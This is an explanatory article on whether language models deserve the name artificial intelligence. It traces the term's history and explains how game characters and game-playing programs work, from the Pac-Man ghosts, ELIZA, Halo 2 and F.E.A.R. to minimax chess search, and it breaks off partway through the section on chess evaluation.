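# Are language models artificial intelligence? How they compare with scripted game characters and game-playing programs

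## Three meanings of "artificial intelligence"

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them, and people who talk about "artificial intelligence" (AI) these days usually mean chatbots like these. Many other people object to calling language models AI. They say a language model is just statistics, a very large version of the autocomplete on a phone, which nobody calls intelligent. The usual reply is that video game players have talked about "the AI" in a game for decades, even though it is often just a set of if-then rules, such as one that makes a guard chase the player on sight. People who call those rules AI, the argument goes, can hardly object to calling ChatGPT AI.

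Writers disagree about whether to call language models AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence, a remark the historian Thomas Haigh discusses in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM. Krycho, in *Naming Policy*, gave up the term for language models because the word "intelligence" comes with centuries of claims about what it is to be human. A blogger argues in *Should we even call it AI?* that the term fits, because it usually means simulated reasoning logic and the game industry has used it that way for decades. The blogger also says that language models don't actually think, but sees no contradiction in calling them AI.

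The term "artificial intelligence" has three meanings that people rarely distinguish. It can refer to a research field and the techniques that came out of it. It can also refer to the intelligence of a machine, though people have disagreed about what intelligence is since at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his conversation test. Finally, it can refer to the goal of building a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Researchers now usually call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions vary.

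If "AI" means the field, the sentence "a chess program is AI" is true, since game playing was one of the central topics of a 1963 anthology used as a textbook in early AI courses. If it means the property, most people would now deny the sentence; Haigh remarks in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that we have all more or less agreed that chess doesn't require intelligence. If it means the goal, the sentence is plainly false, because the program can only play chess.

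Whether ChatGPT is artificial intelligence depends on which meaning is used. It is hard to dispute that ChatGPT belongs to the field, because neural networks, the technique underneath it, were on the agenda from the first funding application. People disagree about whether it has the property. They were also already debating whether language models had reached the goal when the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, though he thought ChatGPT so clearly had not that nobody would debate the matter. A research team had reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what that model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

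Someone who calls language models "just statistics" and someone who points out that games have long used the term AI can both be right, because the first is talking about whether a system is intelligent and the second about how the games industry uses the term. It is a mistake to infer one from the other. "Games have called if-then rules AI for decades, so ChatGPT is intelligent" draws a conclusion about intelligence from the use of a word. "It's just statistics, so it isn't AI" makes the same mistake in reverse. It is also wrong as a claim about the research field, where statistical methods have been ordinary since the 1990s.

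Research in artificial intelligence has also diverged from the goal of general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained that it had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" but had not yet achieved general intelligence, as American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

### The 1955 proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" first appears in a grant application from August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked for money to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. The proposal bases the project on the conjecture that it is possible in principle to describe any feature of intelligence, including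 learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

The Dartmouth proposal's conjecture combines all three senses. It founds a field, it concerns a property, and because it covers *every* feature of intelligence, it also implies the goal. But it claims only that a machine can "simulate" these features, and a machine that does so need not be intelligent, just as a simulated storm is not wet. A page later, the proposal drops this distinction and says that "a truly intelligent machine" will probably improve itself.

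The proposal's seven research topics matter to the dispute about games and statistics because they cover several approaches to AI. One is programming, where the proposal says the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers, more than a shortage of machine capacity. Another is "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's neural networks. A third concerns problems where a machine can check any proposed answer, so that one way to solve them is to try every possible answer in order. The proposal calls this method inefficient and seeks a theory of how much calculation a problem needs. The remaining topics are language, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. Anyone who holds that AI "really" means hand-written rules, or "really" means statistics, has to explain away part of this list. Haigh makes a similar point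 against Chiang, arguing that the approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability.

McCarthy later explained why he chose the name. He and Shannon had edited a collection of papers, and Shannon had wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. Many of the submissions struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the summer project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast" (McCarthy, 1987, *The Dartmouth Conference*). He had a feeling that he had seen or heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody ever found where. In 1988, in a passage Willison quotes, he said he had also chosen the name to avoid cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He didn't want to have to accept its leader, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

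McCarthy warns that his account of the Dartmouth summer project is memory, not history. He recalls that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he asked for, that people came for short stays that only partly overlapped, and that they did no real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play draughts. Newell and Simon continued to call their work "complex information processing" for some years.

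### Dropping the name and taking it back

Researchers have not always wanted to call their work AI. Funders cut back sharply after two sceptical reviews, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973. Researchers call such periods of low funding "AI winters". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence* that work on the practical problems continued through the winters, often without the AI label.

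The AI winter that followed the 1980s shows how little the label had to do with the technique. That decade's boom was in expert systems, programs that automated complicated decisions by applying rules written by people. Haigh reports that when sales slumped, companies kept building the same sort of program but called it "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. The label was also applied unevenly in speech recognition. The US military research agency ARPA had classed its 1970s speech programme as AI, while IBM's speech group, which trained its system on masses of text, including about 100 million words from the company's antitrust litigation, did not think of its work as AI. Neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning". In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme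 committee, but few accepted. Appleton writes in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* that most people in the field rarely use the term "AI", and that using it marks a speaker as an outsider.

The term "artificial intelligence" later came back into use. Haigh finds this strange because the computer industry, which normally sells old ideas under new names, did the reverse. In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, he suggests that "machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, whereas everybody knows artificial intelligence from films and games. This is a historian's conjecture that he doesn't test directly, but it fits Willison's recollection that people building these systems in industry avoided the term "AI" until a few years before ChatGPT.

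People can also stop calling a program AI because it works. Larry Tesler, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, observed that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and people now call this pattern the AI effect. It happened to chess programs and route planners. Phillips (1999) titled an MIT thesis on AI start-ups *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

Haigh traces the effect to how the founders defined the field. Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it ran a payroll or solved a differential equation numerically. The field studied what people did well and computers did badly, so every advance in ordinary computing reduced its subject matter. Even at a given time, whether a method counted as AI could be an accident. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a pathfinding method, and its inventors became prominent AI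 researchers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method, with no connection to AI.

The AI effect is sometimes plain goalpost-moving, but there is a decent defence of the people who stopped calling chess programs AI. They had supposed that a machine would need something like general reasoning to play well. Programs then beat grandmasters using methods that look nothing like human thought and were little use for other tasks. On this view, we learned that playing chess well doesn't require general reasoning, so it was reasonable to stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. This defence concerns intelligence as a property, so it gives no reason to exclude chess programs from the field of AI. It also weakens as a program's skills spread across unrelated tasks, which makes it harder to use against a language model than against a chess program. The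 game guard has been called AI all along, presumably because nobody took the label to mean that it was intelligent.

### Does the name refer to anything?

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples of what people now call AI include programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Giving them one name suggests a single system that can do everything, and so seems able to learn as flexibly as a person. In her view, that impression is what sells the technology. Attempts to define the term rely on human intelligence, which she regards as an ill-defined idea with roots in race science.

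She also holds that the term was marketing from the start, because McCarthy needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and keep Wiener at a distance. By calling their central claim a conjecture, she adds, the proposers avoided having to defend it or define its terms.

The history supports Bender's view of the name. McCarthy's own recollections suggest that he chose it as a banner, and Haigh calls AI a brand that helped researchers win support. But a name picked to win a grant can still come to name something. Bender accepts this, and devotes a section to AI as a research field, with its own conference since 1969. She denies that the term names any *kind of machine*. Her argument that the systems are all separate was stronger when each job on her list needed its own program. A single model can now translate, transcribe speech and produce images, though that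 doesn't make a recommendation engine and a protein predictor the same sort of thing.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, separate several complaints about the term that are often confused. One is that "AI" picks out no fixed class of objects. Another is that there are no agreed conditions for counting as AI, and laws define it in very different ways. A third is that the things called AI may share no common nature. None of these complaints implies the others. Luccioni and LaCroix think the real fault is that speakers switch between methods, products and imaginary future machines without saying so. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use military systems as their example and propose avoiding the word as far as possible and naming the particular system instead.

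Willison had answered similar objections two years before Bender's article. He pointed out that academics have used "artificial intelligence" for their field since the 1956 Dartmouth summer, and that people need a shared word to talk about the technology. "Large language model" is more accurate, but most readers don't know the term, so writers have to explain it every time. If the worry is that people will imagine a robot from a film, he suggested telling them that ChatGPT is not AGI.

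In making this case, he granted that language models are not intelligent in the way humans are, and that "spicy autocomplete" is a pretty good analogy for many of them. He accepted that the term calls up science fiction, that companies use it to attract money and attention, and that real harm follows when people trust these systems with decisions based on a first impression. He also called AGI "infuriatingly hard to define", which is awkward because he wants to use it as the corrective. Two days later, Willison (2024), in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, apologised for his tone, said that there were many good arguments against the term, and described his use of it as a personal decision to go along with the culture.

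After those concessions, the two mostly agree on the facts. Both think the term "AI" leads the public to overestimate the machines. They disagree about whether writers should explain the term or refuse to use it, and neither cites a study of how readers understand it. Willison's argument seems sufficient to justify "AI" as the name of a field. It doesn't show that a language model has the property, and he doesn't claim that it does.

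### Written, searched and trained

Whatever "artificial intelligence" means, we can ask how any program came to behave as it does. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025) frames this as an engineer's question about how AI differs fundamentally from rule-based software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Bender quotes, ask whether the developer specified the behaviour directly in code or it emerged indirectly, for instance through learning from examples or search.

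Noughts and crosses illustrates three ways to make a program play a game. First, the programmer can write the behaviour directly: if the opponent has two in a row and the third square is free, play there. Second, the programmer can supply only the rules and a procedure that looks ahead. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a computer can follow every line of play to its end and choose a move that never leads to a forced loss. This program blocks even though the programmer never wrote a rule for blocking. Third, the programmer can write a formula that turns a board position into a score for each square, and then train it. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them a little after each game so that moves from won games score higher. This program eventually blocks too, and that behaviour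 is encoded somewhere in its parameters.

An observer who saw only the moves might not be able to tell the three programs apart, but they respond differently to a change such as a larger board. The written rules cover only the situations their author thought of. The search still works, though it has far more lines of play to examine. The trained program may or may not cope, depending on what it learned in training, and usually somebody has to train it again.

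Programs that converse differ in the same way. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed written rules that swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" A language model's behaviour comes instead from training on enormous amounts of text. Bender doesn't think this difference goes very deep, since in her view both programs only manipulate the form of language and the user imagines a mind behind it. Ali Alkhatib, whom she also discusses, objects to sorting systems by their construction at all, because he cares about how they take decisions away from people. That is a fair reason not to judge a benefits system by its source code, but it doesn't help much in comparing a game guard, a chess program and a chatbot, because people are arguing about how those are built.

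Programs often mix these methods. The theorem prover that Newell and Simon brought to Dartmouth searched through branching sequences of logical steps, but it abandoned branches according to rules of thumb that its makers had written by hand.

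## How video-game characters are programmed

Video games mix written rules with search, much as Newell and Simon's theorem prover did. In the games industry, "game AI" means the software that controls a game's characters and opponents, whatever technique it uses. Most of it controls non-player characters (NPCs), such as guards, monsters and shopkeepers. Many times a second, the software chooses what each NPC does next.

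Video-game characters have fewer kinds of action to choose from than players might think. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) describes programming the enemies of F.E.A.R., a 2005 shooter, and remarks that "all A.I. ever do is move around and play animations". For example, an enemy takes cover by moving to a spot and playing a crouching animation, and attacks by repeating a firing animation. The hard part is deciding when to switch, where the character should go and which animation it should play. Techniques for programming characters differ mainly in how much of that decision a person has to write out in advance.

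### State machines and the Pac-Man ghosts

Programming a game character usually starts with a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when a listed event occurs. A guard might have three states: patrolling, chasing and searching. The programmer writes a routine for each state, such as walking a route, and a list of transitions. A patrolling guard that sees the player starts chasing. If it then loses sight of the player, it starts searching, and after ten seconds it goes back to patrolling. An event that isn't listed for the current state has no effect. Alexander Nareyek, in ACM Queue, adds that the state machine is mostly a way of designing the behaviour, which developers then write as scripts and ordinary if-then statements.

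The ghosts in Pac-Man, the 1980 arcade game, are unusually well documented because Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, checked their rules against the game's disassembled code. A ghost has three modes, and the rules for switching between them fit in a small table. In chase mode, it usually pursues Pac-Man. In scatter mode, it heads for its own corner of the maze. In frightened mode, it turns blue and wanders, and Pac-Man can eat it.

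| Current mode | Event | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | The timer runs out | Chase |
| Chase | The timer runs out | Scatter |
| Scatter or chase | Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots | Frightened |
| Frightened | The blue period ends | Back to the earlier mode |
| Frightened | Pac-Man catches the ghost | Its eyes return to the pen, and it comes out again |

On the first level of Pac-Man, a timer puts the ghosts in scatter mode four times, for 7, 7, 5 and 5 seconds, with 20 seconds of chase after each of the first three. After the fourth, they chase until the level ends. Toru Iwatani, the designer, varied the ghosts' behaviour because constant pressure would have been stressful and perhaps not much fun, according to Mental Floss' *Up Your Pac-Man Game by Learning the Different Strategies of Each Ghost*.

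In chase mode, the four ghosts seem to have different personalities only because each has its own rule for picking a target. The same code steers all of them. The screen is a grid of 28 columns and 36 rows of tiles. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 10, row 9, counting from the top left, and is moving right. Blinky, the red ghost, is at column 7, row 10, and Clyde, the orange ghost, is at column 16, row 12.

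| Ghost | Rule for the target | Target in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Blinky (red) | Pac-Man's own tile | Column 10, row 9 |
| Pinky (pink) | Four tiles ahead of Pac-Man | Column 14, row 9 |
| Inky (blue) | Find the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, draw a line to it from Blinky, and extend the line as far again | Column 17, row 8 |
| Clyde (orange) | Pac-Man's tile from eight or more tiles away, otherwise his own corner | His own corner |

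To find Inky's target, the game starts from the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, at column 12, row 9. That tile is five columns to the right of Blinky and one row up, and moving the same distance again in the same direction gives the target, column 17, row 8. Clyde is six columns and three rows from Pac-Man, a distance of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 tiles. He turns away because that is less than eight.

The steering code then looks one tile ahead. It rules out walls and reversing, measures the straight-line distance from each remaining exit to the target, and picks the closest exit. Blinky is moving up, one tile below a junction. Going up would put him about 3.2 tiles from Pac-Man, going left 4, and going right 2, so he will turn right. If two exits tie, the order of preference is up, left, down, right. The code ignores walls further on, so a ghost sometimes takes a much longer route than necessary.

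These rules produce one ghost that follows Pac-Man, one that cuts him off, one that is hard to predict and one that approaches and then retreats. The only coordination is that Inky's rule uses Blinky's position, though the result can look like a planned ambush. Some of this behavior is accidental. When Pac-Man faces up, an arithmetic error puts Pinky's target four tiles to the left as well as four tiles up. Pittman concludes that Iwatani's team created an illusion of complex pathfinding with very simple logic and very little code.

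### Decision trees, dialogue trees and ELIZA

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a decision. Nareyek gives the example of a computer opponent in a strategy game that must choose between preparing an attack and concentrating on gathering resources. A hand-written tree might test whether the player's army is larger than its own, then whether there is enough gold for more soldiers, continuing until a branch ends in an order. A plain tree does not keep track of states, so the same test results always lead to the same order.

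Such a tree becomes very large when the right response to each answer depends on all the others. Twenty yes/no conditions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a designer who wanted a separate decision for each would need a tree with that many endings. In practice, designers arrange the tests so that the character usually reaches a decision after a few of them. Twenty tests in a row, where each one either ends in a decision or leads to the next, need only 21 endings. As a result, the character behaves identically in many situations that a person might tell apart.

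The number of possible conversations in a game grows in the same way. In a dialogue tree, the player picks a reply from a menu, the character answers, and another menu appears. With four replies per menu, ten turns allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 conversations, the same number as 20 yes/no choices, because one choice among four is equivalent to two yes/no choices. If branches never rejoined, writers would need 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 answers for the character, so they let branches rejoin. If all four replies lead to the same next menu, ten turns need only 40 answers, but earlier choices then don't affect later turns unless the game stores and tests them.

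ELIZA let people type whatever they liked instead of choosing from a menu. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compares the program to a foreigner who hears "It seems that you hate me" but understands only "you" and "me". The program matches the sentence against the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, builds the reply by replacing the 3 with the third piece, "hate".

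A sentence may contain several words that have templates, so Weizenbaum gave each keyword a rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because he thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, and ELIZA can then ask who it is. If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes brings back an earlier sentence that contained "my". ELIZA uses each template's replies in turn, which delays repetition. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried had about 50 entries.

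ELIZA could answer sentences nobody had anticipated, because the gaps in a template accept any words. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares the templates to simple regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The rules sit in a separate file, called a script, and scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. Anyone can still examine the program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again on an emulator.

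Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can carry on a conversation while knowing almost nothing about its subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a reason. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum says they themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight they credited it with. Some were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human. He expected the impression of intelligence to fade once people saw the rules, because an observer who thinks "I could have written that" stops calling a program intelligent. This is an early description of the AI effect, which also applies to the Pac-Man ghosts.

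### Behaviour trees in Halo 2

Twenty years after Pac-Man, a character in a shooter might drive, throw grenades, hide, search rooms and rescue team-mates, so programmers needed a way to organise all these behaviours. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) explains how the studio Bungie used a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of behaviours that the game checks from the top many times a second to pick what a character does next. Halo 2's core tree had about 50 behaviours. The ones at the ends of the branches are actions, such as shooting, while the ones higher up only choose among the behaviours beneath them.

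Most of them choose with a prioritised list. The game goes down the list and runs the first behaviour that is possible, and if one higher up becomes possible later, it takes over. Isla's example has three entries:

1. Get into a vehicle, if the player is in one.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a vehicle.

Suppose an allied marine is facing an enemy and the player is on foot. The first entry doesn't apply, so the marine fights. If the player then climbs into a jeep, the first entry applies at the next check, and the marine stops fighting and climbs in too. If there is no enemy and a vehicle is nearby, the third entry applies. Isla calls the first entry an impulse, which is a condition with a pointer to a behaviour defined elsewhere in the tree. Impulses let programmers give the same behaviour two priorities without writing it twice.

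Impulses can also be temporary. When a squad leader dies, the game adds a "flee because the leader died" impulse to the other characters' trees for a second or two. Isla could have made them flee directly, but then a soldier might have run away while climbing into the player's vehicle. In the tree, more important behaviours take priority over the impulse. Bungie used the same method to give different species their personalities. The cowardly Grunts have many retreat impulses, and marines have extra behaviours for working together.

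The tree also had to fit in a games console's memory. Isla assumes 100 characters with about 60 behaviours each. If every behaviour kept 32 bytes of information for every character, that would take 100 × 60 × 32 = 192,000 bytes. But a character runs only one behaviour at a time, along with those above it in the tree, and the tree has four levels. Bungie therefore stored one shared copy of the tree and gave each character 64 bytes per level, or 100 × 4 × 64 = 25,600 bytes in total. Adding more behaviours to a level doesn't increase this total.

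Other games use utility scoring. Each possible behaviour gets a number for how desirable it is at the moment, and the character does the one with the highest number. Whatever it is already doing usually gets a small bonus so that it doesn't flip back and forth. This method handles gradual changes well, since an enemy's score for running away can rise as its health falls. Isla considered it for Halo 2 but decided against it for the large decisions. He thought it feasible to adjust two or three scores until the right behaviour was always chosen, but almost impossible with twenty or more. Twenty options make 190 pairs, and changing one score can upset its order against the other nineteen.

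### Planning in F.E.A.R.

Behaviour trees still require a person to decide the order of behaviours. Monolith, the studio behind F.E.A.R., had only one AI programmer and wanted the software to do some of that work. It used a planner, a program that takes goals and possible actions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The underlying state machine shrank to three states, one for moving to a place and two for playing animations.

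The method comes from STRIPS, a planning system that Stanford researchers developed around 1970. Every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before a character can do it, and *effects*, which are true afterwards. Attacking requires a loaded weapon, and its effect is that the target is dead. The effect of reloading is that the weapon is loaded. From these descriptions, the planner works out that a soldier with an empty weapon must reload before attacking, though Orkin never wrote a rule for this.

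A video-game character can find its way with A*, the pathfinding method that the Shakey robot team published. A* joins up waypoints on a map. For each possible next waypoint *n*, it calculates f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. It always continues from the waypoint with the lowest f. If one waypoint is 4 metres along the way with an estimated 9 to go, and another is 6 metres along with an estimated 5 to go, A* continues from the second, because 11 is less than 13. As long as h never overestimates, the route it finds is the shortest.

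F.E.A.R.'s planner uses A* with actions in place of roads. Here g is the total cost of the actions chosen so far and h is the number of conditions still unmet. Orkin (2004), in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, gives most actions a cost of 1 and a plain attack a cost of 5. Take a soldier with an empty gun, no cover nearby and the goal of killing the player:

1. One condition is unmet, that the target is dead. Nothing has been chosen yet, so f = 0 + 1 = 1.
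2. Attack would make the target dead, so the planner adds it at a cost of 5. But attack needs a loaded weapon, and the gun is empty. One condition is still unmet, so f = 5 + 1 = 6.
3. Reload would load the weapon and costs 1. Nothing is unmet now, so f = 6 + 0 = 6, and the search ends.

The planner worked backwards from the goal, so the soldier carries out the actions in the reverse of the order in which the planner found them, reloading and then attacking. If the gun is loaded and there is cover, moving to cover and firing from there costs 1 + 1 = 2, while firing on the spot costs 5, so the soldier takes cover first. Orkin chose the costs to produce this behavior because he wanted the soldiers to look intelligent.

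Characters with the same goals can behave differently if they can take different actions. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks about and opens fire. The assassin clings to a wall, jumps down and attacks with its fists. The rat has no action that can kill anyone, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat keeps patrolling.

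The planner is most useful when a plan fails. In Orkin's example, a soldier sees the player in an office and plans to walk in and attack at close range, but the player shuts the door and blocks it with his body. The software selects a new goal, getting past the door, and has the soldier kick it. The door stays shut, so the game records it as impassable and the planner returns to the goal of killing the player. The pathfinder now leaves out the door and finds a way round the side of the building. After one more round of planning, the soldier goes in through the window. Monolith wrote each action but did not script the sequence.

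### What players saw

Orkin says that F.E.A.R. had no flanking behaviour, although its soldiers seemed to outflank the player. When the player's fire made a soldier's cover useless, a simple routine ordered him to move to other cover he already knew about. If a wall stood in the way, the route sometimes went round the back and came out at the player's side. Soldiers also seemed to make pincer attacks when they moved up to closer cover that happened to lie on either side of the player.

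The last surviving member of a squad would call for reinforcements, and a little later the player would meet more enemies. Those enemies were further along the level anyway, but players assumed the call had brought them. The call had no effect in the game, whereas the soldiers really did come round the side, even though nobody had planned that as a tactic. One player on a forum was impressed that the soldiers not only gave each other orders but followed them. In fact, the game chose the soldiers' lines after it had decided what they would do.

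Some of the unplanned behaviour surprised the programmers too. Soldiers who were too far from a grenade to be in danger turned their heads to watch it land. The planner had ruled out escaping and flinching because of the distance, so it selected the next best action, which Monolith had written for looking towards suspicious noises.

Studios want players to read more into characters than is there. Nareyek says the goal of game AI is to be believable and fun, not to compute the best way to beat the player, and he has no objection to the AI cheating as long as the illusion holds. Butcher and Griesemer, who worked on the first Halo, called their talk about it *The Illusion of Intelligence* and told anyone who had come for tips on making enemies intelligent that "we don't know how to do that". Players can also underestimate characters. The developers had given Halo's enemies a short pause before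 they recognised the player, so that people could strike first or retreat. Playtesters took the pause for a bug and said it made the enemies look dumb, so the studio, Bungie, removed it.

Isla wants players to be able to guess an enemy's reasons, for example that a grunt ran away because it was scared of their sword and turned to fight because they had cornered it. He also wants enemies to make mistakes. Each Halo enemy has its own record of where the player is. Game Developer reports his view that this record should sometimes be wrong, even though a wrong record wouldn't help the enemy win, because it is fun to surprise an enemy who is still watching the place you have left.

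This aim helps to explain why methods from academic AI were rare in games. Nareyek, writing shortly before F.E.A.R. came out, said that game AI had hardly anything to do with academic AI, and that A* was nearly the only thing games had taken from it. Developers thought that neural networks took too much work to develop, tune and test. When a trained character did something odd, it was hard to find out why, and harder still to make its behavior more enjoyable. He names Creatures and Black & White as exceptions. In Black & White (2001), the player teaches a giant creature how to behave by slapping or stroking it, according to lecture slides from the University of Denver. The odd habits it picks up are part of the fun. Researchers have since trained opponents that play some games extremely well, but they mostly trained them to win.

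### What studios use now

Planning spread after F.E.A.R. but did not become the standard. artint.info's *Social Impact* lists Tomb Raider (2013) and Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor (2014) among the games with similar planners. It also describes a variant, hierarchical task networks, in which designers write broad tasks and the steps that can make them up. Killzone 2 used this variant in 2009 and Dying Light in 2015. Jacopin's *Game AI Planning Analytics* (2020) measured three shooters from 2005, 2011 and 2012 and found that the later games called their planners more often. But ten years after F.E.A.R., the conference session *Goal-Oriented Action Planning* (GDC Vault) described the method as not yet established among the traditional ones.

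Studios seldom publish their character code, so the best guide to practice in 2025 and 2026 is the software they build on. Unreal Engine, which many studios license, comes with an editor for behaviour trees and a newer tool called StateTree, which combines a tree of choices with the states and transitions of a state machine. Unity, its main competitor, has a package for drawing behaviour graphs. State machines and behaviour trees therefore seem to remain ordinary tools, though the engines' features are weak evidence of how often studios choose them over planners. Some developers have also begun to connect characters to language models.

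### Where each method breaks

State machines become hard to manage when characters need many behaviours that affect each other. Five states have 20 possible transitions between them, and fifty have 2,450. Monolith ran into this problem with an earlier game, No One Lives Forever 2, where every goal had its own state machine. Unfit policemen stopped to catch their breath while chasing the player, so the chasing machine needed a special branch that no other character used. Late in development, the team wanted characters to turn on the lights in dark rooms, and had to revisit the machine inside every goal. Orkin also describes a man working at a desk who, when the player shot him, finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and fell down dead, because only the machine for working recorded that he was sitting.

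Players can also learn fixed rules. In Pac-Man, the seemingly random movements of the blue ghosts depend on a sequence of numbers that restarts at the beginning of every level and after every lost life. If the player repeats the same moves with exactly the same timing, the ghosts repeat theirs, so players memorised whole routes through the maze. They also found that turning briefly towards Pinky at the right moment can put the ghost's target behind it, which makes it turn away.

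ELIZA failed as soon as a conversation depended on something said earlier. Weizenbaum wrote that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, but ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. If a user said that he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program could not detect the contradiction. Weizenbaum traced this limit to the program itself, so a longer script wouldn't have helped.

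A behaviour tree selects a character's actions according to a set order, so a mistake in that order makes the character behave wrongly. Halo 2's designers could give a squad a "style", a list of behaviours it was allowed to use, but a careless style could leave a character with nothing it was permitted to do. The lead designer and the AI programmer therefore had to approve each style. Isla also estimates that three adjustable settings for each of about 115 behaviours and 30 character types would come to 10,350 numbers, and that finding the one that makes an enemy "feel wrong" would be very hard. Bungie therefore let each character type inherit its settings from another and list only the differences.

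The first limit on planners is computing time, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 different five-step plans. In *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time*, Prévost, Cardon and colleagues put the limit for planning in the style of F.E.A.R. at several tens of characters per frame (one redrawing of the screen). To keep the planner fast, Orkin described the world to it with a short, fixed list of facts, so it could consider only one weapon and one target at a time, which separate software had to choose.

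A planner is also limited to the actions programmers have given it. Orkin's paper lists 36 for F.E.A.R., including one for getting past a blocked door. If the player obstructs a soldier in a way that none of these actions can overcome, the planner finds no plan, and the soldier turns to a less important goal, just as the rat goes back to patrolling.

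## How game-playing programs search and learn

The planner in F.E.A.R. works out a soldier's next actions as if the player would stand still, and plans again when the player moves. This doesn't work in chess, because the opponent responds to every move and looks for the most damaging reply. A chess program therefore has to search through the opponent's possible moves as well as its own.

### Minimax

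*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a computer could choose a chess move, six years before the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White and lower scores better for Black.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
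|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 6 | 1 |
| B | −7, 4, 8 | −7 |
| C | 2, −6, 5 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White should play A, which guarantees at least 1. Move B could lead to 8, the highest score in the table, but only if Black blundered. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because White picks the maximum of Black's minimums. To look further ahead, the program builds a deeper tree, scores the positions at the far end and works backwards, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

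A noughts-and-crosses program can follow every line of play to the end, so it never has to estimate how good a position is. Chess has far too many possible games for that. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked a million lines of play a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He also considered a lookup table that stores the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

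### Estimating who is ahead

Shannon's solution was to look only a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning. The formula that makes the estimate is a heuristic evaluation function, a heuristic being a rule of thumb. Shannon gave an example that adds up points for each side:

| What the side has | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
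| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness (a doubled, backward or isolated pawn) | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

The position's score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score means White is ahead. A weak pawn counts for one point minus a half-point penalty. The king is worth 200 points, more than everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for checkmate.

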